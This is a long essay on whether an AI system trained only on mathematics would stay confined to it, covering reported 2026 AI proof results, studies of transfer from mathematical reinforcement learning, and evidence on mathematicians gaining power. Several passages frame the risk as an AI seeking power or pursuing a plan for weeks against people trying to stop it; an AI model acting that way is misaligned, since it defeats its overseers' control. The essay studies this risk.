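Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an afternoon. Open problems are a harder test because their answers can't be in the training data.

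On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased internal model. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. A group, or result family, can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

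By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Only 42% of the results had a complete formal proof in Lean, so the number of errors may well have grown since then. The most famous result has such a proof, and an outsider has replicated the check. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis says that these zeros all have real part 1/2, and OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote on X that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (The New York Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

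How the model found its proofs matters more to this question than how many it found. If it was a shallow mind in Yudkowsky's sense, we would expect it to have relied on deep search, a broad memory, or both.

The published compute figures don't suggest a deep search. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The zeta result and a case of the Hodge Conjecture fell outside the standard procedure and presumably took far more computing. The average may also leave out failures. OpenAI posed almost eleven problems for each result family it published, so if every attempt took the same amount of computing, each family took about 32 hours. That is still very little search compared with Deep Blue, which examined 20 million chess positions in a tenth of a second, although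 a token isn't equivalent to a chess position.

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. If people had fed the model hints, or discarded hundreds of runs for each success, the low cost would mean much less.

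A wide memory of published techniques is harder to rule out as an explanation, because some of the proofs depend on such techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that two of the proofs use a trick of his, which replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave in the long run). He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in another. The model used the two papers to solve two problems that in Sauer's view "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

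The zeta paper similarly describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote one observer who found "nothing much" original in it. The mathematician Frank Calegari was impressed by what it proved, calling it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined anyone could prove without also proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

Recall alone doesn't explain this. The model had read Sauer's papers, along with everyone else's, but it couldn't have tried every technique it remembered. If it knew 10,000 techniques of that sort, a budget of 20 million tokens would allow 2,000 tokens for each, which is a few pages and far too little to adapt a technique to a strange problem. It must have quickly rejected nearly all of them and picked a few that fitted, which is what mathematicians call analogy in their own work.

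Memory helps less with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some algorithm can tell, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. One way to extend that result is to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions using equations alone, because an algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody had managed to pick them out that way, and the model's proof, if it holds, gets past this obstacle by not needing to. The proof runs to 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

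Only 21% of the release consists of counterexamples, which would be the easiest results to explain by trial and error because a program can find one by chance.

The October results therefore give fair support to the claim that research mathematics requires subgoals, abstraction and analogy. If the typical result took three hours, they give much less support to the claim that it requires long plans.

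### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

The proof that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 took longer. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had wanted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), a timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled starts with "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. It ends 41 days later with "GRH", for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

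Claude had already attempted the problem in the summer with much less help, when Anthropic asked a research version of the model to "take a real stab" at it. It didn't find a proof, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the people supervising it did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. Claude was thus already dividing up work and recovering from dead ends without human direction. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, didn't see how any of those approaches could lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

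In the autumn, Alpöge started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked with number systems that resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. In these systems, a version of the hypothesis amounts to a limit on how many solutions an equation can have. He built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each of these zeros counting many times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even when they are counted this way. If each of N solutions counts m times, then N × m is at most d, so N is at most d/m. For example, if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution counts 20 times, there are at most 50 solutions.

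The number m is the multiplicity. Stepanov used derivatives from calculus to force it to be high, but the whole numbers have nothing comparable. The new proof replaces the multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift makes up for part of what is missing. The proof has to bound a sum over primes, and the length of the chain is about the square root of the size of that sum.

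Reporters who read Alpöge's four-page note disagree about who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker credits Alpöge with steering the work towards the right setting and Claude with supplying the chain, the step Alpöge expects will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Both quote Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

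Alpöge may not be able to settle the matter himself. He wrote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He also hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out.

Later checks showed that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof of the classical hypothesis within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This also confirms what OpenAI's model had proved about the zeta function, because a function with no zeros off the 1/2 line has none with real part above 7/8. But in December there was still no complete human-readable account, and Maynard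 said nobody yet fully understood the proof.

In either version of events, Claude contributed technical ideas beyond those of a specialist who had prepared for years. It is less clear whether Claude can carry out a long plan by itself. In 2021, Ngo had contrasted mathematics, which he saw as mostly pattern recognition, with running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. He imagined an AI that did excellent science for a few days at a time but lost track of the work after a week or a month. Work on the Riemann proof lasted almost six weeks, but Alpöge was there throughout and may have been the one who kept it on track. A system that handles every step brilliantly but needs a person to direct it would be much less dangerous on its own than one that can run such a project alone, though just as useful to the person directing it.

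### The missing test

Neither achievement is much evidence about whether a mathematics-only system could do the same. Claude is a general model. OpenAI hasn't named its model, but says the tests are part of evaluating its frontier models "on mathematics and other sciences". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* likewise describes testing its models on open problems during development.

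The success of general models has at least two possible explanations. Hard mathematics may need abilities that a system can learn only from broad data. General models may also succeed because companies have spent far more on them than anyone has spent on a specialised prover, since they can be sold for almost any kind of work. Tworek's remark about a single system behind the olympiad model and ChatGPT agent fits both explanations, because it could mean that the two tasks need the same skills or only that OpenAI built both products from the same parts.

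Separating these explanations would require training a prover on mathematics alone, with as much compute as a frontier model, and giving it the problems OpenAI posed. If it solved about as many, mathematics at this level would not require broad training data. The prover might still have developed general skills from theorems, so the experimenters would then have to teach it something else, such as an unfamiliar game with bluffing and hidden cards, and compare how quickly it learned with how quickly an untrained network of the same size did. If the prover learned no faster, it would be something like Yudkowsky's shallow mind, and confined ability would hold. If it learned much faster, its skills would have been confined to mathematics only because it knew nothing else.

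A prover that fell far short would be harder to interpret. It might have failed because hard mathematics draws on the rest of human knowledge, or because there was too little mathematics to train on. Large general models train on trillions of tokens, many times more than AlphaProof's network did. Builders could make up for the shortage with a scheme that Ngo mentioned in 2021, in which one part of the system sets problems and another solves them. AlphaProof's practice problems came from a general language model, which this experiment could not use.

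The test would be expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for a frontier model that can only do mathematics. A weak prover wouldn't settle the question, and Yudkowsky expected the danger to grow with the prover's ability, so the test would also carry some risk if he is right.

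## Does training a model on mathematics improve it at other things?

The evidence comes from language models already trained on general text. Researchers train these models further on mathematics, then test them on other subjects. When training on one kind of task improves a model at another kind, they call it transfer. So far, training on mathematics has usually improved coding and sometimes improved reasoning in words. Researchers have hardly tested its effect on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

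### How a reward for correct answers could spread

Most of these experiments use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers a little more likely and every token of the wrong ones a little less likely.

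The program doesn't identify which tokens made an answer correct, so the method favours whatever appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Some of that is mathematical, such as a good choice of substitution. But correct answers to hard problems probably also contain more checking, backtracking from dead ends and splitting of the task into parts, and they may be longer. None of these habits is specific to mathematics. A model that has become more likely to write "But" after a doubtful step may also do so when it debugs code.

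Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for such changes directly. They took text that a model wrote after reinforcement learning on mathematics and checked how highly the model would have ranked each token before that training. In the answer to a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, only 15 tokens had changed rank. Across mathematical problems, the tokens that changed rank were often logical words such as "But" and "So". This fits the idea that training adjusts a few general habits, although it doesn't prove that those habits caused the better scores.

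Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen a model's reasoning. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on six subjects. Answers grew longer during training on mathematics and science, but shorter during training on code, logic puzzles and tables.

### How to measure transfer

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too, but that correlation isn't evidence of transfer. Suppose a company trains a small model and a large one on the same mixture of text. The small model scores 40% in mathematics and 30% in coding, and the large one scores 80% and 70%, so the scores correlate perfectly. The company then trains the small model on mathematics alone until it also scores 80% in mathematics. Its coding score stays at 30%, so there was no transfer. The original scores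 correlated because the large model's size helped it in both subjects.

A proper test would be to train a copy of a base model on mathematics only and compare it with the original on other subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, first did a weaker study, comparing 18 publicly available models with the models their developers had started from. On average, the 18 had gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 in other subjects. But their developers had used different data and methods, and had often mixed several subjects together. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on coding, and one on subjects that depend on knowledge.

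Even in a well-designed study, the choice of summary number matters. Huan and colleagues use a Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. One of their models scores +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, while the model they consider best scores +79.6. Yet the first model got worse at coding. Its score is so high partly because it gained little in mathematics, which makes the denominator small.

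The rest of the explanation is that the model's score on ACPBench, a test of planning questions, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The other two models that Huan and colleagues trained reached 65.4% and 68.6%. Very different kinds of training produced almost the same jump, probably because the base model wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. The raw scores are more informative than the index.

### Coding

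The best evidence for transfer is in coding. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, a paper from Nvidia, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 49,000 mathematical problems and no code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the smaller model's score rose from 37.6% to 44.4% and the larger one's from 53.1% to 58.9%. The gains covered every programming topic, including those with little mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) repeated the finding with stronger starting models.

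Both original starting models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, so they could already reason at length about code before the experiment began. Huan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, one of Alibaba's open models, before anyone had trained it to reason in this way. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematical problems, and other copies with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. The table shows the scores in per cent, with the copy that learned from long worked solutions in the last column.

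| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two copies learned about the same amount of competition mathematics, but the one trained with reinforcement learning got better at programming and the fine-tuned one got worse. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly changes how the model chooses among things it was already inclined to write. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards someone else's wording, even where its own was good enough. Asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model filled its text with words like "Wait" and "Hmm",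 and 158 tokens had changed rank, compared with 14 for the other copy. A revised version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to training on the model's own output, whether or not the training uses reinforcement learning.

The difficulty of the mathematical problems also affects how a model does at other things. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on all their mathematical problems and another mainly on the hard ones. The second copy did better on the AIME, an American mathematics competition (21.7% against 15.8%). But it did worse on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%), and its score there collapsed partway through training. On LiveCodeBench, which is harder, the two copies scored about the same. Training mainly on hard problems to make a model as good as possible at mathematics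 may therefore leave it worse at programming than if the training had included more easy problems.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics generally improves a general model's coding, by 6 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench in these experiments. Hu and colleagues likewise found that mathematics and coding help each other. Companies also have a practical reason to use this effect, because mathematical answers are faster to check than programs. In the Nvidia experiments, checking 1,024 answers took about 4 seconds, while checking as many programs took about 9 minutes. Developers who train a general model on mathematics this way should expect its coding to improve too, and should test for it.

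### Reasoning in words

The results are less consistent for questions in ordinary language. Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points on graduate-level science but less than 3 on medical questions. Much of graduate-level science is calculation, so the larger gain may come from skills close to mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that their mathematics-trained copy's gains didn't extend to knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The result held when they changed the training algorithm, trained for longer, or started from one of Meta's Llama models.

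Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and code. If all these subjects depended on one shared skill, we would expect transfer in both directions. Better reasoning alone may not raise scores on legal questions much because they also require facts and careful reading.

The starting models also differ. Hu and colleagues used a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Huan and colleagues used a model about nine times as large without that training, which had more room to improve. Even with the same starting model and only mathematical training, results in other subjects can go in opposite directions. Among the 18 public models, DeepScaleR gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects, while STILL-3, which started from the same model, improved in mathematics but got significantly worse in other subjects.

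The most surprising failures are in pure deduction. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues about several houses to work out who lives where and who owns the zebra. This requires no outside knowledge, so mathematical training should help if it builds a general skill at deduction. Cheng and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics. The models scored 1.0% and 0.6%, even though the test gives partial credit. A model of the same size trained on six subjects, including such puzzles, scored 39.4%. The larger mathematical models did no better, scoring 0.5% and 1.2%.

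Scores that low could partly reflect trouble with the answer format. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a controlled experiment, where they trained each copy of one base model on 3,000 problems from a single subject. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other subjects, but scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables hardly improved unless the model had trained on those tasks. Mathematical training therefore seems to help a model reason in words when the task resembles mathematics it already knows, but much less reliably on other tasks.

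### Acting with tools over many steps

Agentic tasks are the most important test of whether a model's ability is confined to mathematics, because a system has to act in the world to seek power in it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few suitable tests in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether training on games such as Sudoku and Minesweeper makes a model a better agent, and for comparison they trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone. They tested that copy on ALFWorld, where a model does household tasks by typing commands, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

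The mathematics-only copy completed 11.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 1.3% before training. Its WebShop score, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases, rose from 8.3 to 21.8. But the share of shopping tasks it completed exactly went from 0.9% to 0.5%, a difference well within the noise, so the higher score came from partial credit.

Even this improvement may come partly from learning to answer in the right form. The base model scored 7% on GPQA, where random guessing would give about 25%, and mathematical training raised its score to 35%. A model can score that far below chance only if many of its answers are unusable. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for finishing and for putting its answer where a program can find it. Learning to do this would help in ALFWorld, where a command the program can't read has no effect. Yuan and colleagues also trained only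 one model of each kind, so their error margins don't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a model to write and run Python while solving mathematical problems, then tested it on questions from subjects such as physics, business and biology. It answered 73.6% correctly. A general-purpose version of the same model scored 60.4% without Python and 52.3% with it, so access to Python alone didn't help. The general-purpose version had also received other training, which makes the comparison less clean. The test questions had definite answers, and a chemistry question that ends in an equation still requires calculation. The result shows that skill with a calculating tool can transfer between subjects, but running a project requires much more than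 that skill.

Direct training on agentic tasks doesn't always carry over either. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to handle customer service for airlines and shops, rewarding only the final outcome. Its success rate in telecoms, which it hadn't practised, fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* identifies two features of training environments that correlate with better transfer between agentic tasks: how much information the agent has to take in about its situation, and how much planning the task demands. Proving a hard theorem demands planning, but the problem usually fits in a few lines and stays the same while the model thinks.

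Developers still train agentic skill separately. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training stage with about 2,000 tasks that require a model to use tools in simulated environments. After this stage, the model's scores on two agentic tests rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points. The model had already gone through other reinforcement learning, which evidently had not taught it all the agentic skill it could learn.

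The evidence on agentic work is therefore a modest gain on household tasks by one small model that could barely do them before. That is too little to tell whether training on mathematics turns models into agents. None of these tests resembles the work that would worry a safety researcher, such as pursuing a plan for weeks against people trying to stop it.

### Gains from random rewards

Almost all of these experiments started from Qwen models or models built on them, which is a reason to interpret the results with caution. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematical problems but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding it for particular wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Llama models and OLMo, a family from the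 Allen Institute for AI, improved little under such rewards or got worse.

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from the model's habit of writing Python in the middle of an argument, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, even with useless rewards, about 90% or more contained code. The increase in code can't explain the whole improvement. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would add less than 12.

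A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is a fifth of the current probability, a token at 5% can rise only to about 6%, but a token at 90% can never reach its ceiling of 108%. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and over many random updates the model does more of what it already did most.

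Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that when these researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards push the model from reasoning towards recalling stored answers. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME problems from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, the useless rewards added at most 4.5 points and correct rewards did clearly better.

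*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so two teams can get quite different baseline scores. *Checking the Checkers* says the cause of the gains is an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts and training limits.

Whatever the cause, the finding weakens the case that mathematical skill itself transfers. If random rewards can draw mathematical ability out of a model, correct rewards in mathematics might draw out coding ability the model had acquired by reading code. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account, since the three subjects that improved after training on other subjects are the three that Qwen models had probably seen most often. A good control would be to train a copy of the model on the same mathematical problems with random rewards and test its coding. If its coding improved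 as much as that of a copy trained with correct rewards, solving the problems correctly would have contributed nothing to the gain.

The instructions in a prompt can also draw out ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematical problem.

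Reinforcement learning can probably also build new skill. Researchers can test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter base model with 64 attempts did as well on AIME problems as the trained model. But models trained on zebra puzzles solved some that the base models didn't. The Nvidia team's models also kept their advantage with up to 1,024 attempts. However, this evidence mostly concerns subjects the models had practised, so it is weak evidence on whether training on mathematics can create new skill in another subject.

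Whether mathematical training creates coding ability or draws it out matters a great deal for a mathematics-only system. If transfer consists of drawing out what a model learned from general text, a system never trained on such text has nothing to draw out, and its ability is much easier to keep confined to mathematics. The distinction hardly matters for a prover built on a general model, because its users get a model that codes better either way.

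### A model that has read only mathematics

None of these experiments used a model trained from the start on mathematics alone. Ordinary tests wouldn't work on such a model. Even if it could plan, it couldn't follow an instruction to put a clean mug in the cupboard, because it wouldn't know what a mug was.

The test described earlier, in which a prover trained only on mathematics has to learn something new, avoids this problem, and a university could run a small version of it. The controlled experiments above used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers could train a model at the small end of that range on mathematical text only, then give one copy reinforcement learning on hard problems. They could then train both copies on the same amount of code and compare how fast they learn. If the copy with reinforcement learning learned faster, habits such as checking and splitting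 a task would have transferred without any training on general text. If it didn't, larger models might still show such transfer.

The training text would still be the main difficulty, because mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and have written too few formal proofs to train even a small language model well.

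## Do people who are very good at mathematics gain power outside it?

Nobody has yet built a strong AI system that has learned only mathematics, so people often look to human mathematicians to guess what one could do. Most great mathematicians have had no unusual power over anyone, which suggests that the skill is strategically harmless. But a few have become very rich, helped to build weapons or governed countries. The online post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* describes an argument people make from such cases, that a famous person changed society through superior intelligence, so an AI with even more intelligence could change it more. The post then lists objections to this argument.

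### Famous cases

James Simons, a geometer, left his university in 1978 to trade currencies. In 1982 he founded Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that hires mathematicians and scientists to find patterns in market prices. He was a major donor to the Democrats for years and had a fortune of about $30 billion when he died in 2024. Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who helped run the firm, was one of the largest donors to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

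John von Neumann helped work out how explosives could compress the plutonium in an atomic bomb, and in 1955 he joined the commission that ran the American nuclear programme. Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman and their colleagues at Bletchley Park broke German military codes during the Second World War. Paul Painlevé, known for his work on differential equations, was prime minister of France for about nine weeks in 1917 and seven months in 1925. Nicușor Dan, a mathematician with two gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, won Romania's presidential election in 2025.

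Counterexamples are just as easy to list. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, then turned down a Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry, spent his last two decades in seclusion. Napoleon made the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace his interior minister, dismissed him after six weeks, and later complained that Laplace had brought the spirit of the infinitely small into government. Turing belongs on both lists. His work helped to win a war, but in 1952 a British court convicted him over a relationship with a man, and he lost his security clearance.

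Neither list settles the question without base rates. Suppose a country has 20 million adults, 1,000 of them research mathematicians, and 50 prime ministers in a generation. If the prime ministers were chosen at random from those adults, the expected number of mathematicians among them would be 0.0025. If one mathematician became prime minister, that would be 400 times as many as expected, but the other 999 would never have held the office, so both sides could cite the same person.

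The comparison group matters too. Suppose 20 of the 50 prime ministers were lawyers, from a profession of 20,000. One lawyer in 1,000 would have become prime minister, the same rate as for mathematicians. Mathematics would then be no better a route to office than law, and both professions might do well only because they attract clever people from well-connected families.

### What became of gifted children

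The largest body of evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 talented people in five groups. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that researchers found four of the groups by giving children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an exam for American university applicants. An easier test couldn't have distinguished very good children from extraordinary ones.

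*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. Four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies.

If such companies have 50,000 top executives in total, in a workforce of 150 million, about 0.03% of workers hold these jobs. The participants would then have reached them about 70 times as often as the average worker, although nearly 98% of participants did not reach them.

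*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) covers a more select group of 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By their thirties, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of the population and 23% of people in the top 1% for ability. Extra ability therefore still made a difference to academic success well beyond the cutoff for the top 1%. By 38, 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities, and 15% held patents, compared with about 1% of Americans.

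Their record outside research was good but less impressive. Fourteen had founded companies, two were vice-presidents of Fortune 500 firms, and one advised the president of the United States on national policy. Among the 225 who reported their income at about age 33, the median was $80,000. Many leaders reach the top only in their fifties, so the group may have gone on to do more than these figures show.

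However, the study can't isolate the effect of mathematical ability. Both scores were in the top 1% for 94% of the 320, so almost all were also very good with words. Parents who enter a 12-year-old for a university entrance exam probably help in other ways too, and comparisons with the general population don't separate that help from the child's ability.

### Chief executives and top earners

Studying everyone, not only the gifted, better shows how much ability contributes. Military service was compulsory for Swedish men until recently, and the army tested nearly all of them at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (*Are CEOs born leaders?*, 2018) matched the scores of 1.3 million men with later records of who ran companies. About 26,000 of the men had become chief executives.

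The cognitive test covered inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, but had no mathematics section. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored what economists call noncognitive ability, which here included willingness to take responsibility, sociability, persistence, emotional stability and initiative.

The median chief executive of a large company, one with assets above about $1.3 billion, had scored higher than 83% of men on the army's cognitive test and higher than 92% in its interview. He was also taller than 74% of them. When Adams and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait predicts who becomes a chief executive, noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. A centimetre of height had about the same predictive weight as 0.9 IQ points. These are correlations, and they don't show that boards choose chief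 executives for their height.

Together, the three traits account for only about 10% of the pay premium of large-company chief executives, on the logarithmic scale that Adams and colleagues use. These men earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions, and 9.7 times as much after adjusting for the traits.

Studies disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) used the cognitive ability scores of 59,387 Swedish men. They found that ability rises with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year ($57,300) and then levels off, and that the top 1% of earners score slightly worse than the men who earn just less than them, according to Fortune (2023).

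Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with about 336,000 Finnish men and found that the relation gets steeper near the top instead of reaching a plateau. He couldn't explain the difference, and his paper is a preliminary draft. The Finnish test does include arithmetic, and the arithmetic part had the strongest relation with earnings. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that mathematical skill itself raises earnings. However, the average cognitive score of the top 1% of Finnish earners was only at about the 80th percentile, so most of them were not exceptionally clever.

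### Three explanations for the modest link

Mathematical skill may be of little use for gaining power. Politicians and executives depend on other people's trust, but a mathematician can produce a valid proof without it. Laplace's six weeks in office and the weight on noncognitive ability in the Swedish data fit this explanation. The Finnish arithmetic scores count against it, as does Simons, whose firm made its money with statistical models. If the explanation were right, it would be reassuring about AI provers, because one could become much better at mathematics without getting any closer to having power, even if it had the goal of gaining it.

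Alternatively, mathematicians may not want power, as Perelman plainly didn't. Kell and colleagues found that participants whose mathematical scores were stronger than their verbal scores tended to go into science and engineering, while lawyers, from whom many politicians come, had more balanced scores. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this argument more generally in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal, and that people link intelligence with dominance only because the two went together in primate evolution.

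Preferences can't be the whole explanation. Adams and colleagues found about 18,000 men who worked in management and had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Of these, 3,610 ran smaller companies, so they evidently didn't mind being in charge. But the study's figures imply that the data included only about 145 large-company chief executives, so most of the 18,000 couldn't have had such a job, however able they were.

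If mathematicians are harmless because they have little interest in power, a machine's safety depends on its goals. The human record would then offer no reassurance about a prover whose goals included gaining power, because most of the people in that record weren't seeking it. A mathematician's indifference also doesn't restrain a more ambitious employer.

The remaining possibility is that turning skill into power requires other people and institutions. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and coordinate, so a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. It points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

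The famous cases fit this explanation best. In 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues had to write to Winston Churchill because they couldn't get enough clerks and machine operators. Painlevé needed votes to hold office. Someone with Simons's talents in 1880 would have had no computers and no electronic price data. People may also be unwilling to help the cleverest candidate. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* describes research in which people saw leaders with an IQ above 120 as less effective, whatever their actual performance.

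On this account, what a machine can do depends on what people give it. A prover cut off from the outside world gains nothing, but the same prover with a trading account, a staff and a legal department might do what Simons did. AI Impacts adds that people will probably own such systems and sell their work, in which case the owners will get the money and the power that comes with it.

These explanations can all be partly true, and none of the studies was designed to separate them. Researchers could do so by following mathematicians who leave for business or politics and comparing them with equally ambitious people who scored as well on general tests but never studied mathematics. If the mathematicians did no better, their mathematical skill would not help them gain power in other fields. If they did much better, the scarcity of powerful mathematicians would be due more to a lack of interest.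 If their success depended mostly on which organisation they joined, institutions would be the main constraint.

### From mathematicians to machines

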